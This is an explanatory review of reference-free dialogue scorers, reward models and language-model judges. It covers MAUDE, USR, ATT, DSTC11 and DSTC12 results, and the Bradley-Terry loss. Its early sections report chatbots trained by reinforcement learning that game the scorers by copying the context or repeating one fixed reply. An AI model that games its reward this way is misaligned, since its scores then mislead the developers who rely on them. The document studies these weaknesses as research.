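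Human replies scored higher than both the learned strategy and plain copying only when MAUDE was used on PersonaChat. Sinha and colleagues had trained MAUDE on PersonaChat, so it may have been better at detecting bad replies in familiar conversations. This exception is doubtful because the fixed reply made up only about 70% of the trained chatbot's output, and an appendix gives the average reward for all the chatbot's replies as 0.98, which is higher than the human score.

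The scores for human replies may contain an error. On DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues, five of the six scorers have identical averages for people and a retrieval chatbot. The chatbot may have been choosing the true reply from its list, or someone may have copied a row by mistake. An error could change some of the close comparisons, but scores such as 0.998 are near the maximum whatever the human average.

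Deriu and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the learned replies, which they describe as obviously flawed. Most are, but one fixed reply for EmpatheticDialogues, "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?", would suit many sad stories, and a high score for it is often reasonable. The fault is that the chatbot gives everyone the same reply, which a scorer that judges one reply at a time can't detect. The researchers used simple measures of how often replies repeated and how much they overlapped with the context to identify the strategy automatically in 13 of the 18 combinations.

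### Why copying and fixed replies work

Copying and fixed replies exploit different weaknesses. A copy of the context is closely related to it, so even an ideal scorer trained on random negatives might overrate copying. Copying also makes hidden words easy to predict, because they all appear in the context. On DailyDialog, copied replies scored 0.811 on the hidden-word part of USR, compared with 0.409 for human replies.

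An ideal scorer trained with one random negative for every true reply would give any fixed reply an average score of at most 0.5. Its score for reply r in context c is x/(1 + x), where x = p(r|c)/p(r). For a fixed reply, x averages 1 over all contexts, because p(r|c) averages p(r). The curve x/(1 + x) flattens as x grows, so the average score can't exceed the score at x = 1, which is 0.5. USR's retrieval part, however, gave a fixed reply about loving music an average of 0.977 on PersonaChat. It had therefore learned its task imperfectly, probably because its negatives included nothing like this odd reply.

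More varied negative examples might help. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a scorer, ATT, to distinguish human replies from machine-written ones. They then trained a chatbot to fool it, added the chatbot's replies to the scorer's training data as negative examples, and repeated the process with a fresh copy of the chatbot. After about 30 rounds, the scorer's accuracy stayed above 75%, even against chatbots from earlier rounds.

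In the 2022 test, ATT was the only scorer that never rated copying above human replies. The repeated training probably wasn't the reason, since an earlier version without that training already recognised copied turns 97.7% of the time. But on PersonaChat, ATT gave 0.813 to a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words, while human replies averaged 0.002. ATT was trained on Reddit, and its scores had a correlation of −0.10 with human ratings on PersonaChat, so it was a poor scorer for these conversations even without an attack.

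*DEnsity* (2023) instead measures how far a reply's features lie from the centre of a normal distribution, allowing for how much each feature usually varies. This worked better than a classifier on replies with repeated words, copied turns or contradictions. But those replies came from an existing dataset, which is an easier test than a chatbot trained to find new weaknesses in the evaluator.

### Was RoBERTa-eval an exception?

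Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 finding no "magic responses" that always earned high scores from RoBERTa-eval, their scorer fine-tuned on human ratings. This doesn't conflict with the later results. Zhao and colleagues describe no systematic search for such replies and didn't train a chatbot against their scorer, while Deriu and colleagues didn't test RoBERTa-eval. A search for a single magic reply would also miss copying, which produces a different reply for each context.

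RoBERTa-eval may be less likely than the scorers in the 2022 test to give bad replies high scores, because it learned from human ratings of bad replies, but probably few of those replies copied the context. AutoJudge also learned from ratings of ordinary chatbots' replies, and it failed as a reward for reinforcement learning.

### Is a reference-free metric a model of the task?

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that this weakness affects all reference-free metrics. A text generator can be viewed as a function θ(x, y) that scores each possible output y for an input x, together with a method of finding the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) takes the same two inputs. It therefore defines a generator too, whose output is

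the y that maximises M(x, y)

This generator gets the best possible score by definition. Other systems can raise their scores by imitating it, even if people write better text. A metric that needs a reference is harder to exploit this way, because a system doesn't have the reference when it generates text.

The evidence comes from translation and summarization. One of the metrics, Prism-src, scores a translation by its average log probability under a translation model. When the researchers used that same model to translate a German sentence about a man with a hangover, it wrote that he "has only one powerful cat", because *Kater* can mean "hangover" or "cat". Prism-src gave this translation −0.4 and the correct human one −1.6 (higher is better). In German-to-English translation, only one competing system scored below the human references.

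Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates also worked. On German-to-English translation, this method reached a COMET-QE score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best competing system. Metrics that compare text with references generally rated the optimised outputs as average or worse. Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of these outputs, so they couldn't directly measure how bad the outputs were.

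They also used each metric's own best output in place of a human reference. The correlation between systems' similarity to this output and their scores from the metric averaged 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. They take this as evidence that metrics give higher scores to outputs like their own. But good translations of the same sentence usually resemble each other, so a metric without this bias could also produce a high correlation.

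*Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2021) had tested for bias more directly by checking whether Prism ranked the systems most similar to its own model higher than people did. It found no strong bias. Prism's own translations had only about average BLEU scores among the systems it evaluated, yet it ranked those systems usefully. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists, but that the earlier study found no evidence that it harmed the rankings. The earlier study is the better guide for comparing finished systems, because that task depends on the rankings. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, cite both papers and call for further research.

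The formal argument is correct, but it would apply equally to a perfect metric, whose highest-scoring output would be the best possible text. The important question is how bad a real metric's highest-scoring text is. In the dialogue experiments, which covered several scorers, it was often very bad. The experiments give less support to the idea that a scorer favours replies from the model it is built on. The scorer built from Blenderbot's language model gave Blenderbot's replies average scores of 0.07 to 0.10 and human replies 0.15 to 0.26, although one scorer is a weak test.

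Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose problems and paying for human references to measure progress. This advice suits translation, where references were still useful in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that reference-based metrics beat large language models at scoring individual segments. The advice is harder to follow for open-domain dialogue, where a good reply may have nothing in common with the reference.

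### Measuring with a score and optimising it

A scorer can fail badly as a reward and still be good at comparing finished chatbots. In the 2022 study, crowd workers rated replies from people and seven chatbots on PersonaChat. USR's retrieval part ranked all eight in the same order as the workers did, which a random ordering would do one time in 40,320. Its average scores ran from 0.390 for the chatbot with the lowest human rating to 0.927 for people. But it also gave the fixed reply about music 0.977, which is higher than all eight averages.

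The ranking was accurate because none of the chatbots had been trained to raise the scorer's ratings. Their bad replies had ordinary faults, such as being off topic, that the scorer could detect. Reinforcement learning produced replies unlike any of these, so the measured agreement with human raters no longer applied.

Choosing among existing replies is a milder form of optimisation. If score and quality are linearly related, AutoJudge's correlation of 0.57 means that a reply two standard deviations above average in score should be about 1.1 standard deviations (0.57 × 2) above average in quality. Picking high-scoring replies should therefore improve quality, but by less than it raises the score.

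Deriu and Cieliebak had AutoJudge choose among the replies of five chatbots. People rated the resulting conversations 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 100 conversations for each, but the conversations didn't collapse as they had under reinforcement learning.

Optimising for one metric can also inflate scores on similar metrics. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose one. Similar metrics also gave the chosen translations higher scores, but human raters found them no better than the system's ordinary output. When the researchers chose translations using several metrics combined, the raters did see a significant improvement. The organisers of a 2025 translation competition (Kocmi,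 Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) note in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to choose their outputs, and say that human ratings will replace it.

Comparing finished chatbots by score is also risky, even if nobody has tried to raise the scores. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* reports that on Topical-Chat, USL-H's scores correlated more strongly with reply length (0.36) than with human ratings (0.32). A chatbot could therefore score higher just by writing longer replies. A developer who tests hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the highest score is also optimising for the score, even without using it in training. That developer needs human ratings, or at least a very different scorer, to check whether the chosen version is better.

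## Are these scorers still useful beside language-model judges and reward models?

According to *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024), language-model judges had replaced BERT-based scorers in research on dialogue evaluation by 2024. A judge is a large language model prompted to rate or compare replies. It needs no dialogue-specific training, and a developer can switch it from scoring relevance to scoring empathy by editing the prompt. USR and USL-H needed a separate trained model for each quality.

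In *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the context and the reply, named a quality such as appropriateness, and asked for a single score from 1 to 5. ChatGPT sometimes continued the conversation instead of scoring the reply, so they had to ask again.

Whole-number scores produce many ties. If a model reveals its word probabilities, researchers can get a finer score by asking a yes-or-no question. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *xDial-Eval*, asked open models whether a reply was relevant and computed

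score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2 therefore returns 0.75.

Language-model judges share one limitation with the older scorers. Joko (2026), in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, points out that most judges still rate single turns with a fixed history, so they miss how a whole conversation develops.

### Reward models learn from preferences

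A reward model takes a context c and a reply r and returns one number, s(c, r), just as an unreferenced scorer does. The difference is in the training data. People compare two replies to the same context, and the model learns to score the preferred reply, r⁺, above the other, r⁻. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians, which assumes that

P(people prefer r⁺) = σ( s(c, r⁺) − s(c, r⁻) )

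Training minimises

J = −log σ( s(c, r⁺) − s(c, r⁻) )

The loss J is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred reply leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. J keeps falling as the lead grows, whereas RUBER's ranking loss is zero once the true reply leads by 0.05. If 88% of people prefer one reply, the average J is lowest when that reply leads by log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so the size of the lead reflects the share of people who prefer that reply.

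The loss alone wouldn't turn a relevance scorer into a quality scorer. Suppose a researcher applied it to true and random replies instead of human preferences. For two replies A and B, the odds that A is the true one are

( p(A|c) / p(A) ) ÷ ( p(B|c) / p(B) )

The ideal lead is the logarithm of these odds, which is the PMI of A minus the PMI of B. The scorer would again learn how strongly each reply is tied to its context. With human preferences, if people liked the two replies equally, the ideal lead would instead be zero.

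Human comparisons can also teach a model to favour true, helpful or interesting replies, if the raters recognise them. But they are expensive, and reward models typically need thousands of labels, according to *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same context, so adding 5 to every score for one context doesn't change the loss. As with RUBER, training therefore doesn't force scores to be comparable across contexts.

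### Encoders against ChatGPT in 2023

*xDial-Eval* compared the two kinds of scorer on 14,930 rated replies from 12 English datasets, which the researchers also translated into nine languages. The encoder-based scorer, PoE, learned to separate relevant replies from irrelevant ones. For this test, the researchers rebuilt it on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder with 550 million parameters. These are average Pearson correlations with human ratings of relevance:

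| Scorer | English | Ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| PoE | 0.464 | 0.431 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 0.471 | 0.424 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.565 | 0.465 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and PoE, averaged | 0.558 | 0.489 |

PoE matched the ChatGPT of early 2023, but the test favored PoE because it measured relevance, which negative sampling teaches. LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model much larger than the earlier scorers, was nearly useless when prompted. But it beat both PoE and ChatGPT after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 200,000 examples of good and bad replies and conversations, generated automatically like the earlier scorers' training data.

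*Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition held that year as part of the eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11). Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues won its multilingual task by combining ChatGPT's ratings with four scores from XLM-RoBERTa. These measured whether the reply was well formed, whether it was the true next turn, how predictable its words were, and how engaging it was. The team based each score's weight on its correlation with human ratings in the development data.

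For single replies, the winning entry had an average Spearman correlation of 0.49 across English, Chinese and Spanish, compared with 0.18 for the organisers' baseline. The baseline averaged the reply's similarity to the previous turn and its probability under a small language model, without using a language-model judge. The winning entry combined ChatGPT with encoder-based scorers, so its score doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed, but Mendonça and colleagues report that ChatGPT outperformed typical encoder-based scorers.

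The figures for whole conversations are less reliable. The winning entry averaged 0.69 and the baseline 0.50, but Spanish counted for a third of each average and had only three test conversations. Without Spanish, the averages are 0.62 and 0.35. In a separate task with paraphrased English conversations, the baseline won 0.48 to 0.30, though on only 59 conversations.

### Small models on newer chatbots

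The next competition, DSTC12, used 120 conversations from late 2024 between students and six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Teams had to predict human ratings of ten qualities, from empathy to avoiding repetition (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). They could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the strongest judges can do.

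Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*. They prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also trained a regression model for each quality on ModernBERT, an encoder with 395 million parameters. The organisers' baseline was a prompted Llama-3-8B. The table gives Spearman correlations. The organisers ranked teams by average absolute correlation, and the third column includes the signs.

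| Scorer | Average, signs ignored | Average, signs kept | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B judge | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| ModernBERT regression | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Team's prompted models | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The organisers ignored the signs of the correlations because some teams might have reversed a scale. But this gives a scorer credit for ranking conversations backwards on a quality, and even random scores for 120 conversations would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.07. With the signs kept, the small encoder does as well as the baseline judge. The judges were clearly better on overall quality, which is probably what most developers want to know. Still, the best correlation there was 0.38, with a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.52 for 120 conversations.

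The encoder had done much better on held-back development data, where its average correlation was 0.42. Its correlation for relevance fell from 0.79 there to −0.10 on the test. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting and note that the rating scales changed. For relevance and three other qualities, most development ratings lay between 6 and 10 on a scale that ran to 100, so some raters may have used a ten-point scale. If so, the encoder could have got its high correlation by detecting which batch a conversation came from, without judging its quality.

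All the automatic scorers also favoured the Mistral chatbot, which people ranked significantly lower. Mendonça and colleagues think this preference probably explains much of the drop in performance between development and test data. The older scorers made the same kind of error when scoring whole chatbots, and here the language-model judges made it too.

*AutoMetrics* tests a way to combine judges with older metrics when a developer has few human ratings. A language model first writes 17 judges for the task, most of them covering a single criterion or rubric. The system then searches a collection of 48 published metrics for relevant ones and runs the chosen metrics and judges on the rated examples. Finally, it combines their scores by partial least squares, which finds the weights w that maximise

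cov(Xw, y)², where w has length 1

X holds the standardised scores and y holds the human ratings. In the solution, each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. A metric with a correlation of 0.3 gets three times the weight of one with 0.1, even if the two largely measure the same thing. The system keeps the metrics with the largest weights and repeats the calculation.

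Ryan and colleagues report Kendall correlations, which count pairs of replies. The measure is the number of pairs that the scorer and the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by all pairs. It usually gives lower values than Spearman's. On ratings of chatbot helpfulness, the results were:

| Scorer | Kendall |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on ratings | 0.039 |
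| Best published metric | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-32B judge | 0.334 |
| AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B | 0.342 |

The combination barely improved on a single judge here, though it helped more with product descriptions, where the correlation rose from 0.272 to 0.382. This ModernBERT learned from the ratings alone and failed, whereas RoBERTa-eval did well with few ratings after first learning to tell true replies from random ones. ModernBERT's failure is evidence against training an encoder directly on a small set of ratings, but it doesn't count against negative sampling.

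### Judges make mistakes too

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) argue that language-model judges are unreliable on realistic conversations. Their dataset, UPHELD, contains hundreds of conversations by professional writers on everyday tasks such as choosing a car or fixing a printer. Chatbots including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 wrote alternative next turns, and five people compared each one with the writer's own turn.

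Four versions of a language-model judge had correlations of 0.23 to 0.40 with the ratings of content, while a plain cosine similarity between sentence vectors reached 0.58. The content ratings measured how closely a chatbot's turn matched the writer's, which favors the cosine because it compares the two turns directly. The paper describes its judges as reference-free, so giving a high score to a good reply that differed from the writer's could lower a judge's correlation.

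Subasic and colleagues reply that their tasks leave little room for different answers. When GPT-4o answered the same UPHELD turn twice, it rated the content of the two answers as similar in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. But people may vary much more than GPT-4o does. Their raters also marked whether each turn was reasonable, which is closer to what an unreferenced scorer measures, but all the chatbots did similarly well.

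Combining metrics worked better on UPHELD, where a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) reached 0.63 for content. But on conversations from LLM Arena, the random forest fell to 0.23, below every individual metric. A simple linear regression was more consistent, reaching 0.59 on UPHELD and 0.50 on LLM Arena.

*MPCEval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reference-free metrics undervaluing human writing in group conversations. BARTScore, which measures how probable a text is under a language model, gave a person's turn a very low score. The judge G-Eval and the trained evaluator UniEval rated a machine-written turn as more engaging, although the researchers thought the ideas in both turns were equally new and relevant. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, but the paper's wider results are more worrying for metrics based on probability, including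 the hidden-word part of USR. On a scale where higher means more predictable, human turns averaged 0.23 and machine-written turns 0.84. A metric that rewards predictable wording will therefore tend to score machine-written turns above human ones, whatever their quality.

### Do the old rated datasets still test anything?

Most of the datasets behind the earlier results contain replies from obsolete chatbots. In one example from Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, a speaker who chats with clients online is asked what service they provide, and Mitsuku, an older chatbot, answers, "Is there only one?" GPT-4 rated this reply 2 out of 5 for relevance, but gave 5 to replies from two 2024 chatbots in the same context. When nearly every reply is fluent and relevant, ratings of those qualities can't distinguish between chatbots.

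Replies have also become much longer. Average reply length ranged from 11 to 22 words across the 12 datasets that *xDial-Eval* used, but chatbot turns in the DSTC12 test averaged 193 words. Two full exchanges from that test exceed BERT's limit of 512 word pieces, while ModernBERT can accept about 8,000.

To test judges on better text, Mendonça and colleagues had three members of their laboratory rate 100 conversations written by GPT-3.5. The raters found no fluency errors, but they did find contradictions and lapses of common sense, which the judges often missed. For overall quality, GPT-4 had a Spearman correlation of about 0.38 with the raters under each of three prompting methods, and GPT-3.5 had 0.19 to 0.27. For coherence, no judge exceeded 0.27. Most of the conversations were coherent, and such limited variation also lowers correlations, but GPT-4 was still far from dependable. These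 results are from 2024, and today's judges are much stronger.

The old datasets are still a reasonable minimum test, because a scorer that can't spot an LSTM's off-topic reply is unlikely to be useful for anything harder. But a high correlation on these datasets is no longer good evidence that a scorer can rank current chatbots. BERT-based scorers trained on random negatives were not tested on either the GPT-3.5 conversations or UPHELD, so the case against using them on modern replies is based mainly on how they were trained and on their weak results with the best chatbots of 2020.

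### How much cheaper is a small scorer?

A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word piece it reads. By this estimate, a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 20 times as much computation as ModernBERT to read the same conversation. The judge must also write its answer one word piece at a time, and any explanation adds to the delay.

The saving shrinks when a developer wants several scores. Elizabeth and colleagues trained a separate ModernBERT for each quality, so rating all ten qualities requires processing the conversation ten times. The DSTC12 baseline produced all ten ratings from one prompt, which reduces the encoder's advantage to about two to one. A single encoder with ten outputs would restore most of that advantage. The encoder also needs suitable training data, and for a one-off comparison of a few hundred replies, preparing that data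 would probably cost more than running a judge.

### Ranking replies and filtering data

A small scorer makes more sense when it makes the same narrow decision many times. *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation* (Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker, 2023) describes one built for Athena, a chatbot that people spoke to through Amazon's Alexa. At each turn, several programs proposed replies, some from scripts and others from databases or collections of trivia, and Athena had to choose one. Speed mattered to the team, which mostly kept neural text generators in the background because they were slow and hard to control.

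The researchers first trained BERT to distinguish true from random replies in Topical-Chat. They then fine-tuned it on sets of Athena's own candidate replies, in which people had marked the good ones. Besides the last four turns, the ranker received the current topic and the name of the program that proposed each reply. The table shows how often each method's first choice was a good reply, in 89 test cases:

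| Ranker | Good first choice |
|---|---|
| BERT, trained for Athena | 70.8% |
| Athena's hand-written rules | 56.2% |
| DialogRPT, length of discussion | 47.2% |
| DialogRPT, true or random reply | 42.7% |
| FED, best two of eight qualities | 41.6% |
| DialogRPT, upvotes | 29.2% |
| DynaEval | 21.3% |

DialogRPT resembles a reward model, but most versions learned from the behaviour of Reddit users instead of comparisons people were paid to make. The version trained on upvotes did worse than the one trained to recognise random replies. A preference signal is therefore better than random negatives only if it reflects what the developer wants, and Reddit users may upvote replies more for their opinions than for being good conversation.

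Training on Athena's own replies made the biggest difference, although the top result comes from 89 cases and has a 95% interval of about 61% to 79%. Harrison and colleagues then tested the ranker in 6,358 live conversations. The average user rating rose from 3.64 to 3.77 out of 5, and the average length rose from 15 turns to 25. The increase in length may be exaggerated because the new ranker's group included only conversations in which it had chosen at least one reply, and longer conversations gave it more chances to do so.

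Trained scorers are also used to filter training data. For DSTC11, Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues used COMET, a reference-free translation scorer, to select machine-translated conversations. They kept only the top-scoring 5% for the model that checks whether a reply is well formed, because training on poor translations would have made it worse at that check.

The DSTC12 organisers used a newer version of COMET to choose a translator. GPT-4o mini scored 0.715 and GPT-4o scored 0.712, so they picked the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Human checkers then found translation errors that changed whether a reply was safe. These errors mattered most for this task but were not visible in the average score. The organisers translated the test data again with GPT-4o.

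Safety filtering is the closest current equivalent to what the old scorers did. A second DSTC12 task asked teams to label a reply as safe or unsafe from the context and the reply. The organisers used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with only 1 billion parameters, as the baseline. They measured how often a system ranked a randomly chosen unsafe reply as more dangerous than a safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best team reached 0.96 on general hazards in several languages. When safety depended on local laws and customs, the best result was the baseline's 0.51.
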